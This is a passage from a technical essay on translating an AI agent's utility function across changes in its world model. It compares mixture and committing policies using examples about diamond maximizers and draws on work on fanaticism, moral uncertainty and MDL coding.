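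If the old utility depends only on a variable that meets the conditions exactly, prediction-equivalent bridges must assign the same utility to each new state. (The paper doesn't discuss bridges, but this follows easily.) Each part of the world determines the variable, so two different values can't produce the same observation. If two bridges gave the same new state different values, they would therefore predict different observations, and one observation would rule out at least one of them. Types 6 and 6b don't meet this requirement because no observation distinguishes them. "Made of diamond" comes closer, since a chemist could identify a stone from either half.

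Not every pair of observables has such a variable. The guarantee also covers only situations where the two models agree, and an agent that remakes matter on a large scale may create situations outside that range. Still, Wentworth and Lorell argue that minds often arrive at the same concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which they couldn't do if they hadn't already narrowed down the likely meanings.

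### Knowing what the designers believe

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask when human feedback is enough to determine what the human values. In their theory, a person values an outcome by adding up its features, each with its own weight. But the person's feedback depends on the features they *believe* are present. Let Λ be the map from feature weights to the true values of outcomes, and E the map from the same weights to feedback. The ambiguity that remains after all the feedback is in is

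Λ(ker E ∩ V),

where V contains the weightings that are possible to begin with, and ker E contains those that would produce zero feedback on everything. The agent can add anything in this set to the person's values without contradicting their feedback. The ambiguity disappears if the features the person believes they see, taken over all observations, can be combined to give the true features of every outcome.

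In one example, a person rates four pieces of code, which may contain security holes or syntax errors and may be simple or valid. Only one piece has a security hole, and the person misses it. An agent could therefore conclude that security holes are *good* and still match every rating. A fifth piece, with a hole that the person notices, removes the ambiguity. The person still misreads the earlier piece, but the agent can account for this and interpret the rating correctly.

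An agent is unlikely to know a person's exact features, so Lang and Forré show when it can use a richer set of its own. It can do this if some linear map turns its features into the person's, both for real outcomes and for what the person believes about observations. That linear map gives rise to a morphism, their term for a map between the two belief models that preserves values and feedback. The agent doesn't have to find the morphism. If no ambiguity remains in the agent's own model, every reward function that fits the feedback gives the right values, so the agent acts the same whether it commits to one candidate or averages over all of them.

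Getting the beliefs right is the hard part, because the agent's model of the person has to miss whatever the person misses. Lang and Forré suggest prompting a capable AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, but they call this speculative, since the prompt might change the AI's answers without changing its internal representations in the same way. Their theorem is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's because it assumes the agent already knows how the person goes wrong, which the agent can't learn from behavior alone.

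## Can a bridge with a tiny probability decide what the agent does?

Bridges with almost no probability usually have no effect on what a mixture agent does. But an improbable bridge can settle a decision if the stakes under it are enormous, or if all the actions are worth the same under the probable bridges. A ceiling on utility deals with enormous stakes but not with ties.

### A cloud worth 10^40 diamonds

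Suppose the diamond maximizer can either make a million diamonds or vaporize its carbon into a hot cloud, a state it has never seen. The favored bridge has nearly all the posterior probability, and under it the cloud contains no diamonds. Another bridge agrees with the favored one except on this state, which it maps to an old state with 10^40 diamonds. The exception adds 100 bits, so this bridge has a probability of about 2^−100, or 8 × 10^−31.

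To the mixture agent, the cloud is worth

2^−100 × 10^40 ≈ 7.9 billion diamonds,

so it vaporizes its carbon, although it is practically certain that it will end up with nothing. The committing agent makes the million diamonds.

Now suppose utility stops rising at a million diamonds. The cloud is then worth 2^−100 × 10^6, or about 8 × 10^−25 diamonds, so the mixture agent makes the million diamonds too.

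Without the ceiling, even a much longer exception might not make the bridge harmless, because numbers can grow much faster than the programs that describe them. Suppose each extra "ten to the power of" adds 10 bits to a program. Adding one divides the bridge's weight by 1,024 but can raise the number of diamonds from 10^10 to 10^(10^10), a one followed by ten billion zeros.

### When the sum has no value

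*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that this kind of growth can leave expected utility undefined. In the paper, the environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent chooses an input, and its utility depends on the output. It has tested finitely many inputs, and its hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the results. Each of these functions has a positive probability, and the probabilities may shrink very fast, as long as they stay above some positive computable function. Weights based on program length meet this condition.

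For each program in a numbered list, de Blanc builds a hypothesis that reproduces all the known results but, on untested inputs, gives an output whose utility has an absolute value at least as large as the number the program prints. The largest number printed by any of the first n programs exceeds any given computable function of n infinitely often. (If some computable function were at least as large from some n onward, one could write a program that finds its own place in the list, computes the function there and prints a larger number.) The hypotheses' probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function, so infinitely many products of probability and utility have an absolute value of at least 1, and their sum can't converge. The sum always converges if the utility function is bounded, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

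*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that keeps acting and observing, and whose utility depends on everything it perceives. If a program can find perceptions that guarantee ever higher utility, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. De Blanc lists four ways out:

- The agent's utility could depend on something other than its perceptions. The theorem then doesn't apply, though a similar one might.
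- Its utility function could be uncomputable. For example, the length of the shortest program for its perceptions has no upper limit but has a finite expected value.
- It could consider fewer environments.
- Its utility function could be bounded, which de Blanc thinks may be the simplest approach.

An agent with bridges already takes the first way out, because its utility depends on states of the world, but it still has the same problem. (De Blanc's theorems are about environments, and the extension to bridges is ours.) Suppose that the old model has a state with m diamonds for every whole number m, and let s be a new state that the agent has never visited. Given a bridge that fits the log, we can make a copy for each m that sends s to an old state with m diamonds and is otherwise unchanged.

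The log doesn't involve s, so all the copies fit it equally well and differ only in length. The copy for m needs at most K(m) bits more than the original, plus a constant. Up to a constant factor, the mixture's value for s is therefore at least

Σ m · 2^−K(m),

where K(m) is the length of the shortest program that prints m. Infinitely many terms exceed 1, since numbers like 10^(10^10) have very short programs, so the sum is infinite. Every action with some chance of leading to s then has infinite expected utility, and the agent can't rank these actions. If the old model also has states of unlimited negative value, the sum has no value at all.

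The committing agent avoids this sum because it uses only one bridge, but it still averages over what its new world model predicts. If that model is a mixture of all computable environments, an action may produce 10^40 *real* diamonds under some hypothesis with a probability of 2^−100, and de Blanc's argument applies again. Committing would avoid this problem only if the agent also committed to a single world model, as Hibbard's agent does.

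### What a bridge can't do

Translated utility is always an average of old utilities, so it lies between the utilities of the worst and best old states. Any bounds on the old utility function therefore also apply to the translated utility under every possible bridge. In the original corridor, every old cell has a utility of 0 or 1, so a bridge with probability 2^−100 can change the value of a destination by at most 2^−100.

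People who are unsure which *moral* theory is right have no such protection. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, consider someone who ranks options by expected utility and accepts any ranking on which all the theories agree. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that this person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with a positive weight for each. A single theory with unbounded utility then makes the sum unbounded, however improbable the person thinks that theory is. Beckstead and Thomas mention that My Favourite Theory avoids this because it follows only the most probable theory. This rule is the moral counterpart of committing to the shortest bridge. A mixture over bridges gives an unbounded utility function only if the old one was already unbounded.

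The old range helps little if it is very wide. If the old model allows for up to 10^80 diamonds, a bridge can outweigh a million diamonds even when it trails by 245 bits, about enough to store 31 characters of plain text. Utility that adds up over time is also a problem. If the corridor agent scores 1 for every step it spends in the right cell, 10^40 steps there are worth 10^40, unless later steps count for less.

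### Ties among the probable hypotheses

AIXI-atomic is Arbital's name for the agent that believes only in universes of classical atoms and explains quantum experiments by positing a giant computer made of those atoms. This agent tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer, though Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would actually do. In effect, it cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon, meaning carbon atoms with no smaller parts.

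An agent that accepts nuclear physics can end up doing the same. Suppose it gives a probability of 1 − 2^−100 to a nuclear world model, paired with a strict bridge that maps every state without fundamental carbon to an old state without diamonds. Under this pair, every action is worth 0. The remaining 2^−100 goes to the giant computer, paired with a bridge that reads off the atoms outside it. Under this second pair, action x is worth 0.6 and action y is worth 0.5. The mixture agent does x because its expected value is about 8 × 10^−32 higher than y's, even if x would destroy every ordinary diamond on Earth.

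A ceiling on utility can't prevent this, since all the utilities in the example are already between 0 and 1. The committing agent ignores the giant computer, but then all its actions tie at 0. If it does nothing in a tie, it never does x, but if it turns to the next most probable pair, it does x as well.

By the mixture agent's own standard, ignoring the improbable pair lowers expected utility by at most 2^−100, so designers can keep that pair from deciding the action at almost no loss. The pair also decides only when x and y are nearly tied under the nuclear model. If x were worse there by even a billionth, the agent would choose y. Subtracting a billionth of a unit of utility for taking any action, under every hypothesis, would be enough to make this agent do nothing.

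### What a ceiling costs

Unfortunately, a ceiling on utility can itself produce near-ties. Suppose that n diamonds have a utility of

1 − 2^(−n/1,000,000),

so that each further million closes half the remaining distance to 1. The agent has n ordinary diamonds. It can make another million, or it can make a million glass beads that count as diamonds only under a bridge with probability 2^−100. Under that bridge, ordinary diamonds are worth nothing.

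Another million diamonds would add ½ · 2^(−n/1,000,000) under the favored bridge. The beads would add ½ under the improbable bridge, and the mixture agent multiplies that ½ by 2^−100. So once it has more than 100 million diamonds, it switches to glass beads. Making the improbable bridge one bit longer would only delay the switch by a million diamonds.

Beckstead and Thomas have a similar example about people. In a utopia with a well-documented happy past, historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a terrible history. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the records are false. If value is bounded, the second policy can be better, because a world with a good past is already so close to the upper bound that benefits to everyone add almost nothing.

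"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" argues that every way of keeping tiny probabilities from deciding a choice has a drawback. In its opening story, the devil offers a series of trades to someone who has one more year to live. Each trade multiplies the number of happy years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by 0.1 percent of its current value. Every trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting any years at all is below 1 in 10^21. The paper calls a theory *reckless* if it recommends giving up any certain good for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough one. A *timid* theory sometimes refuses a slightly smaller chance of a payoff, no matter how much bigger the payoff gets. To be neither, a theory would have to allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. An agent that maximizes expected value is reckless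 exactly when value has no upper limit, and timid exactly when it has one.

Timidity also makes decisions depend on things the agent can't affect. If a million diamonds already exist in another galaxy, an agent whose utility stops rising at a million has no reason to make one here. Beckstead and Thomas find this dependence hard to accept in a theory of what is good. Designers who only want predictable behavior might accept it more easily, because the ceiling needn't reflect what they think diamonds are worth. They would still have to choose the ceiling before the agent changes models, because otherwise they would be replacing the old goal instead of translating it.

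### Cutoffs and shorter lists

Instead of limiting utility, designers could have the agent ignore every bridge whose probability is below some threshold. This removes the cloud bridge, but it can also remove most of the posterior. In the earlier example, the shortest bridge has probability 1/5 and competes with 1,024 rivals that differ only in how they fill in the details of one rule. Each rival has a probability of about 0.0008, so a threshold of 0.001 removes them all, and 80 percent of the total probability with them. Beckstead and Thomas raise the same objection to ignoring improbable outcomes, since any outcome can be divided finely enough to fall below the threshold.

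*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) mentions more careful versions. One ignores any possibility at least n times less probable than the most probable one. For bridges, this limits the bit gap. With n = 200, it would still remove all 1,024 rivals. Another removes the least probable items until their probabilities add up to a fixed total. With a total of 1 percent, it would remove only 12 of the 1,024, and the rule doesn't determine which 12.

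Beckstead and Thomas suggest discounting extreme payoffs instead of improbable possibilities. The agent sets aside the best payoffs up to a total probability of, say, 1 in 100,000, does the same with the worst, and compares the averages of the rest. It uses the extremes only to break ties. This handles the cloud, because its 10^40 diamonds are among the payoffs the agent sets aside. But it doesn't help an agent like AIXI-atomic, because the ordinary payoffs all tie at 0 and the tie-breaker makes the agent do x after all. The rule is also very sensitive to probabilities near the threshold. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is never better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

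Tarsney argues that people who dislike betting on tiny probabilities should also object to large sacrifices for tiny *changes* in probability, even when no single outcome is improbable. But a rule that always refuses such sacrifices produces cyclic preferences. His proof also applies to bridges. Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable bridges and 1,000 deals, one for each bridge. Each deal adds one diamond under every bridge but removes 1,001 diamonds under its own. An agent that always accepts a certain gain when it raises the probability of a loss by only 1/1,000 accepts every deal. Under each bridge it then gains 1,000 diamonds and loses 1,001, so it is worse off whichever bridge is right.

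The mixture agent refuses the first deal because the expected loss is 1.001 diamonds and the gain is only 1. Tarsney would rather allow incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. An agent with such preferences could accept most of the deals and stop before the series left it worse off for certain.

A shorter list of hypotheses, which is another of de Blanc's suggestions, helps only if it leaves out the right things. A finite list makes every sum finite, but the cloud bridge may still be on it. Limiting bridges to a certain length doesn't do much either, since short programs can print huge numbers. It would work better to limit what a bridge can *find*. Suppose that no bridge may translate a state into more diamonds than the state has atomic nuclei. A cloud made from twenty tonnes of carbon has about 10^30 nuclei, so at a probability of 2^−100 it is worth at most 0.8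 diamonds. (A world model that contains more nuclei could get around this limit.)

### The case for taking the bet

Some philosophers think that an agent should accept bets like the one on the cloud. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) argues that for any tiny probability and any modest value, there is a finite value so large that a gamble with that probability of getting it is better than getting the modest value for certain. Wilkinson agrees that this sounds absurd but argues that denying it is worse.

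One of his arguments is that multiplying all the values in a choice by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. An agent whose utility stops rising at a million diamonds breaks this rule. It prefers a 50 percent chance of 1,000 diamonds to 400 for certain. But if we multiply all the amounts by 2,000, it prefers 800,000 for certain to a 50 percent chance of 2 million. Wilkinson shows that anyone who rejects the gamble must either break the rule too or accept that some arbitrarily small drop in probability outweighs any increase in value.

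Another argument is about events in the ancient Indus Valley, which nobody can now affect. Suppose someone would reject a particular gamble however much good or bad happened there, but is extremely unsure how much did. If this uncertainty is spread widely enough, the gamble is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total value, and more likely to reach some totals. A very weak principle of rational choice then requires taking the gamble. So this person must prefer the gamble now, even though they know that years of research into the Indus Valley would make them reject it, whatever they found.

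Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the general principles behind such arguments contradict fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies relies on one of these principles, that adding the same far-away lives to two options never changes their ranking. Let lottery W create 2^n happy lives if a coin first lands heads on toss n. Lotteries X and Y have the same chances as W but create one life fewer in each case, so W is better than either. By the principle, two copies of W, one here and one far away, are better than X here and Y far away. But Russell uses an extra coin to arrange X and Y so that together they always create exactly as many lives as the two copies of W.

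Restricted versions of the principles still support fanaticism. Russell leaves the question open, but Wilkinson argues in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the premises of an argument of this kind are defensible.

All these arguments take the tiny probability as given. For bridges, it comes from the length of a program, which depends on the programming language. The cloud is worth about 7,900 times as much as the million diamonds, so a language that made the cloud bridge 13 bits longer would reverse the decision. This dependence on language seems to me a better reason to distrust the bet than the smallness of 2^−100. But being unsure about the language doesn't solve the problem. A 1 percent chance that the proper weight is 2^−80 would raise the average weight above 2^−87, which favors the cloud even more.

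### If the shortest bridge is wrong

The committing agent ignores all these improbable bridges, but it depends entirely on the shortest one. Suppose that the shortest bridge has a probability of 0.95, a rival has nearly all the rest, and the cloud bridge has 2^−100. The agent can do one of three things:

- make a million stones that count as diamonds only under the shortest bridge
- make 990,000 stones that count under both the shortest bridge and the rival
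- vaporize its carbon

| | Committing agent | Mixture, no ceiling | Mixture, ceiling of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | million stones | cloud | 990,000 stones |
| Diamonds if the shortest bridge is right | 1,000,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
| Diamonds if the rival is right | 0 | 0 | 990,000 |
| Average over these two cases | 950,000 | 0 | 990,000 |

Without a ceiling, the mixture agent almost certainly ends up with nothing. The committing agent ends up with nothing in one case out of twenty, when the shortest bridge is deviant. The mixture agent with a ceiling always gives up 10,000 diamonds but avoids both losses. Its remaining exposure to the cloud bridge is at most 2^−100 of the utility range.

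This result depends on the rival having a reasonable share of the posterior. If the rival's probability is only 0.001, the mixture agent will give up at most about 1,000 diamonds to satisfy both bridges, so it makes the million stones and is as exposed as the committing agent. Someone might create such a one-sided posterior on purpose. Arbital credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with the idea that distant superintelligences could simulate copies of an agent, which couldn't tell itself apart from them, and so control what most probably causes its sensory data.

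The improbable bridge may be the right one, like the honest translation that was 100 bits longer than its rival. In that case, a ceiling or cutoff that keeps the cloud bridge from deciding what the agent does would also keep the honest bridge from outweighing the deviant one.

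## Do different bridges measure utility on the same scale?

The mixture agent adds up utilities from different bridges, which makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same thing under each bridge. One reason to think it does is that every translated utility comes from the same function, the old U. If ten diamond-bound atoms are worth 10 under one bridge, they are worth 10 under all of them.

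The choice of unit and zero point doesn't matter either. If the designers had written kU + c instead of U, with k positive, every translated utility V(s, b) would become kV(s, b) + c. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the average over bridges would change in the same way, and the ranking of actions would stay the same.

People who are unsure which *moral* theory is right often lack this advantage, because each theory has its own k and c. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that some theories are comparable anyway. In one of their examples, the first theory adds up everyone's well-being, and the second adds up everyone's except Richard Nixon's. The two theories agree on the value of everyone else's well-being, which gives them a common unit. Similarly, two bridges that differ only over carbon-14 agree on the value of ordinary diamonds, so they have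 a common unit too.

But averaging over bridges can still be questionable even if they share a utility function. A bridge may have no translation for some states, make little difference in utility between actions, or count the valued things in smaller units.

### A state with no translation

Suppose the diamond maximizer discovers a form of squeezed carbon in which each nucleus has four close neighbors, but the electrons move freely instead of belonging to particular bonds. Bridge P fills in the old model's bond lists with each nucleus's nearest neighbors. Bridge Q translates only bonds between definite pairs of atoms, so it has no translation for squeezed carbon.

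| | P (2/3) | Q (1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 atoms of ordinary diamond | 10 | 10 |
| 14 atoms of squeezed carbon | 14 | undefined |

If the agent treats "undefined" as 0, squeezed carbon averages 9.3 and the agent makes ordinary diamond. If it ignores Q for this state and gives P the full weight, squeezed carbon is worth 14 and the agent makes that instead. The first rule also depends on where zero is on the utility scale. If we subtract 3 from every old utility, ordinary diamond is worth 7 and squeezed carbon averages 7.3, so the agent switches to squeezed carbon even though its goal hasn't changed.

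MacAskill and Ord recommend averaging only where every theory gives a quantitative verdict and the verdicts are comparable. By that standard, the mixture policy doesn't apply here until someone completes Q. One completion counts squeezed carbon as diamond and another doesn't. If each takes one extra bit, they have a probability of 1/6 each, and squeezed carbon averages 11.7. Averaging over completions treats Q's missing verdict as ordinary uncertainty, but it makes the choice depend on how many bits each completion takes. The committing agent doesn't need Q completed while P is the shortest bridge, but if Q were the shortest, it couldn't compare the two actions.

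### When little is at stake

Now suppose the old utility is the share of all carbon that is diamond, a number between 0 and 1. The narrow bridge translates carbon in distant dust clouds as carbon. The agent can't reach those clouds, so under this bridge the share stays between 0.50 and 0.52 whatever the agent does. The wide bridge counts only carbon within reach. The bridges also rank the agent's three plans in opposite orders.

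| Plan | Narrow (0.64) | Wide (0.36) | Plain average | Normalized by range | Normalized by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.36 | −0.51 |

Plan 3 has the highest plain average, even though it is the worst plan under the more probable bridge. This may seem to give the narrow bridge too little weight. Moral philosophers have proposed two ways to give theories more equal influence.

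Range normalization, which the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed, rescales each theory so that its best available option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Applied to the bridges, it favors plan 2. Variance normalization subtracts each theory's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. It favors plan 1, the committing agent's choice. With only two plans and two bridges that disagree, both methods would always choose the plan that the more probable bridge ranks higher.

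In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to normalize theories by their variance. One of their arguments treats a theory's values for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that gives every option the same value has no influence on a decision. Any other theory's distance from the nearest such theory is proportional to the standard deviation of its values. So if "equal say" means equal distance, the theories need equal variances.

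However, they recommend this only for theories with no common unit. To show what normalizing does to theories that have one, they compare a view that values only humans with a view that also values other animals. Both give a world of 100 humans a value of 100. Adding 800 animals raises the value to 500 on the second view and leaves it at 100 on the first. If we rescale both views to run from 0 to 100, the 100 humans are worth only 20 on the second view, although both views originally gave them the same value.

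Range normalization does the same to the narrow bridge. It stretches a range of 0.02 to a full unit, so each change in the share of diamond counts fifty times as much as it does under the old goal. On the old goal's scale, plan 1 beats plan 3 by only 0.02 under this bridge. Unless the probabilities are wrong, the mixture agent should keep the plain average and choose plan 3.

Variance normalization also depends on how the agent lists its options. If the agent lists two equivalent ways of carrying out plan 3 as separate options, the standard deviations change and plan 2 overtakes plan 1, even though the list has only gained a second copy of the last-place plan. MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving every option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that this doesn't help when the agent gains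 a separate option that duplicates an existing one, and that such a duplicate shouldn't affect the choice either.

### Stones or crystals?

Suppose next that the old utility counts diamonds, and that every stone the agent can make consists of a thousand tiny crystals. The coarse bridge translates each stone as one diamond, while the fine bridge translates each crystal as one. Suppose also that the coarse bridge counts only ordinary carbon and the fine bridge counts only carbon-14.

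| | Coarse (0.99) | Fine (0.01) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ordinary stones | 10 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 2 carbon-14 stones | 0 | 2,000 | 20 |

The mixture agent makes the carbon-14 stones. If both bridges measured utility in stones, that option's average utility would be only 0.02. Counting in pieces a thousand times smaller offsets a difference in bridge length of about 10 bits.

*Moral Uncertainty* calls one theory an *amplified* version of another if it ranks everything identically but makes every difference larger by the same factor. In the book's example, Sophie used to value her family's welfare above that of strangers and now values everyone's equally. She could have made this change by valuing her family's welfare less or strangers' welfare more, and the second change would produce an amplified version of the theory produced by the first. Gustafsson objects that the usual arguments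 for a moral theory don't favor one amplitude over another, so any division of probability between the versions is arbitrary.

For bridges, the amplitude has a definite meaning. The fine bridge implies that the old model would have counted one of these stones as a thousand diamonds. If the agent's log from that time records a similar stone as a single diamond, the fine bridge fits badly and loses probability. The factor of a thousand is arbitrary only if the log contains no evidence about it.

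Rescaling the bridges until they agree about some familiar object can fail, because the result depends on which object we choose. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Matching the two theories on the value of nine more years of life for a sixteen-year-old gives one exchange rate, and matching them on nine more years for a sixty-four-year-old gives a rate nearly twice as high. The two bridges have the same problem if they agree that a stone made of a single crystal is one diamond. Matching them on that stone changes nothing, but matching them on a stone of a thousand crystals divides the fine bridge's values by a thousand, which erases a real disagreement about what the old model would have counted.

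### Following a favorite theory

The committing policy corresponds to My Favourite Theory, the rule of following the most credible moral theory. The mixture policy corresponds to a rival rule, maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an action, and the rule averages it across theories, weighted by their probabilities.

*In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that its rule gives consistent choices over time without any exchange rate between theories. It claims that the rule's main rivals either need such a rate or are vulnerable to a moral version of a money pump, a series of trades that each look good but together leave the agent worse off for certain.

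One rival rule, My Favourite Option, is to do whatever is most likely to be right, but it can lead someone through a series of trades to a worse option. MacAskill and Ord give an example with three almost equally probable theories. Two of the three rank B above A, two rank C above B, and two rank A′ above C, so someone who follows the rule trades A for B, B for C, and C for A′. But all three theories rank A′ below A. An agent that made every trade that most of its bridges rated as an improvement could lose diamonds in the same way.

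MacAskill and Ord also object that My Favourite Theory ignores the stakes. Suppose an action is slightly better under a theory with a probability of 51 percent, but gravely wrong under a theory with a probability of 49 percent. My Favourite Theory still recommends the action. Its defenders can answer that nobody has shown the stakes to be higher under the second theory, since that claim assumes an exchange rate between the two theories. This answer doesn't work for bridges, because the old utility function supplies the rate. When the corridor agent risks 0.9 under one bridge to gain 0.1 under another, both numbers are on the same scale.

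Another objection is that splitting a theory can change which theory is the favorite. Sophie gives 60 percent credence to utilitarianism, which permits killing one person to save ten, and 40 percent to a theory that forbids it. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and gives each 30 percent. Her favorite theory now forbids the killing, although she has heard no new argument against it.

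Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as versions of the same one if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and Ord answer with the example of someone who gives 2 percent probability to utilitarianism and 1 percent to each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. The versions agree about today's choice but might disagree about some rare future one, so they count as separate theories. Utilitarianism is then the most probable single theory, so the person follows it despite being 98 percent confident that its recommendation is wrong.

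Gustafsson thinks this example relies on one of two ideas. The first is that people should do what is most likely to be right, which again exposes them to money pumps. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, but that requires a good way to group theories, which My Favourite Theory could also use. Gustafsson adds that it may be right for a theory with an arbitrary detail to lose credence to its variants.

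That last point suits bridges well, since every arbitrary detail takes extra bits. But the counting rule gives odd results for them. In the earlier example, the shortest bridge has probability 1/5, and its 1,024 rivals share one rule but differ over ten rare isotopes. If the agent might meet all ten isotopes, the rivals count separately and the shortest bridge is the favorite. If it is certain to meet only one, the rivals merge into two groups with probability 2/5 each, making both more probable than the shortest bridge. So an agent's policy for ordinary carbon could depend on whether it will ever come across a particular isotope.

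MacAskill and Ord also argue that people should handle moral and factual uncertainty the same way, because they may not know which kind they have. For example, someone might be sure that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons, and not know whether the doubt is about chickens' minds or about what makes something a person. They say it would be bizarre if the kind of doubt made a great difference to whether to eat chicken.

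The committing agent does make such a distinction. Let it choose between an ordinary diamond of 10 atoms and a lump of 40. In one version of the choice, it knows that carbon-14 doesn't count, and the lump has a 1/3 chance of being an ordinary diamond instead of a carbon-14 one. In the other, it knows that the lump is carbon-14, and a bridge with probability 1/3 counts carbon-14. The lump averages 13.3 atoms both times, but the committing agent takes it only in the first version. (If there is no fact about what the old goal meant, this argument loses much of its force.)

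### Worse whichever bridge is right

Eight years after defending My Favourite Theory, Gustafsson gave an argument against it that requires no exchange rate. In a version with bridges, bridge L counts only light carbon and bridge H counts only heavy carbon. They start with equal probabilities. A report will soon raise the probability of one of them to 0.6, and each is equally likely to be the one raised. The agent's options will depend on which one it is.

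| Report favors | Option | Value under L | Value under H |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 5 light diamonds and 1 heavy | 5 | 1 |
| L | 4 of each | 4 | 4 |
| H | 1 light diamond and 5 heavy | 1 | 5 |
| H | 4 of each | 4 | 4 |

The committing agent follows the favored bridge and makes the lopsided set both times. Suppose L is right. The report then favors L with probability 0.6, so before it arrives, the committing agent's plan has an expected value of

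0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

Always making four of each would give 4. By symmetry, the numbers are the same if H is right. The committing agent therefore follows a plan that is worse in expectation under *both* bridges, and showing this only requires comparing values within the same column.

The options in this example depend on the report, which may seem suspicious, but Gustafsson removes this dependence in a longer example. After the report, an independent coin toss decides whether the agent can make 7 light diamonds and 1 heavy one, or 1 light and 7 heavy. The agent can always make 6 of each instead. The committing agent makes the lopsided set only when it is better under the favored bridge. With the same probabilities as before, this plan is worth 5.3 under each bridge, while always making the even set is worth 6.

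Range and variance normalization have the same fault. In the first example, when the report favors L, the two options differ by 1 under L and by 3 under H. Normalizing makes these differences equal, so a light diamond counts as much as three heavy ones. When the report favors H, a heavy diamond counts as much as three light ones. The agent's exchange rate between light and heavy diamonds therefore changes with the report, and it makes the lopsided set each time.

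The mixture agent makes four of each, because the lopsided set averages only 3.4. As Gustafsson notes, an agent that averages at a fixed exchange rate can never follow a plan that is worse than some available alternative under every theory. It maximizes a weighted sum of the values under each theory, with positive weights, so the alternative would have a higher sum and the agent would have preferred it. The exchange rate can be arbitrary, as long as it never changes.

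A committing agent could try to avoid this problem by choosing a plan before the report and sticking to it. If it breaks the initial tie in favor of L, it plans to make the lopsided set when the report favors L and four of each otherwise. That plan is worth 4.6 under L and 2.8 under H, so it is no longer worse than the even plan under both. Gustafsson objects that such an agent ignores new evidence about which theory is right and gives one moment a special status without good reason. *Money-Pump Arguments*, his book from the same year, also rejects sticking to a plan as a solution. The objection about a special moment seems weaker for a machine, since its designers have to switch it on at some point. But an agent that sticks to L's plan can't use later evidence to correct its choice of bridge, which is a serious drawback when the first choice may be wrong.

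My Favourite Theory's main attraction is that it needs no exchange rate between utility functions. That gives an agent little reason to commit to one bridge when all its bridges share a utility function. This advantage would matter more if the agent were also unsure which old goal to translate. Suppose one designer wrote a function that counts diamonds, another wrote one that measures their clarity, and the agent doesn't know whose to use. Each function has its own k and c, and neither determines how many diamonds a given gain in clarity is worth, so any rate might be arbitrary. Gustafsson suggests that averaging at an arbitrary but fixed rate may still be the best approach, unless it is irrational to be unsure about morality.

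## What does normalized maximum likelihood change?

Both policies rely on the lengths of two-part codes. But MDL researchers now regard the two-part code as a rough first version of the theory, which Grünwald calls "crude" MDL. Refined MDL encodes the data in one part, without naming a hypothesis first. Its main tool is a distribution called normalized maximum likelihood (NML). If refined MDL is the better theory, it might also give an agent a better way to handle bridges. (The literature on NML doesn't discuss bridges, so the applications to them here are our own.)

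### Codewords that nobody sends

Suppose the laboratory tests one carbon-14 sample and reports either "yes", meaning diamond, or "no". Bridges F and G have equal prior weight. The probability of "yes" is 0.9 under F and 0.2 under G.

A two-part code spends 1 bit on naming a bridge and then encodes the report with that bridge's help. Either bridge can go with either report, so there are four codewords. A codeword of L bits uses up 2^−L of the total probability, which gives these shares:

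| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Named bridge F | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Named bridge G | 0.10 | 0.40 |

A sensible sender picks the shorter codeword for each report, so it names F for "yes" and G for "no". It never sends the other two codewords, but they still use up 0.15 of the probability. Any code that reserves several codewords for the same data wastes probability this way.

The mixture and NML are two natural ways to recover the 0.15. The mixture adds up each column, which gives "yes" 0.55 and "no" 0.45. NML keeps only the largest number in each column and divides each by their sum, 0.85, which gives "yes" 0.53 and "no" 0.47.

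### Coding regret

Coding regret is the number of extra bits a code uses on given data compared with the hypothesis that fits those data best in hindsight. After a "yes", the best bridge is F, which would have needed 0.15 bits. After a "no", it is G, which would have needed 0.32 bits. No code can match both, because it would have to give the two reports probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, which add up to 1.7.

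| Code | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Regret after "yes" | Regret after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mixture | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.71 bits | 0.83 bits |
| NML | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.77 bits | 0.77 bits |

In general, NML gives a data set x the probability

NML(x) = max P(x | b) / S, with S = Σ max P(y | b),

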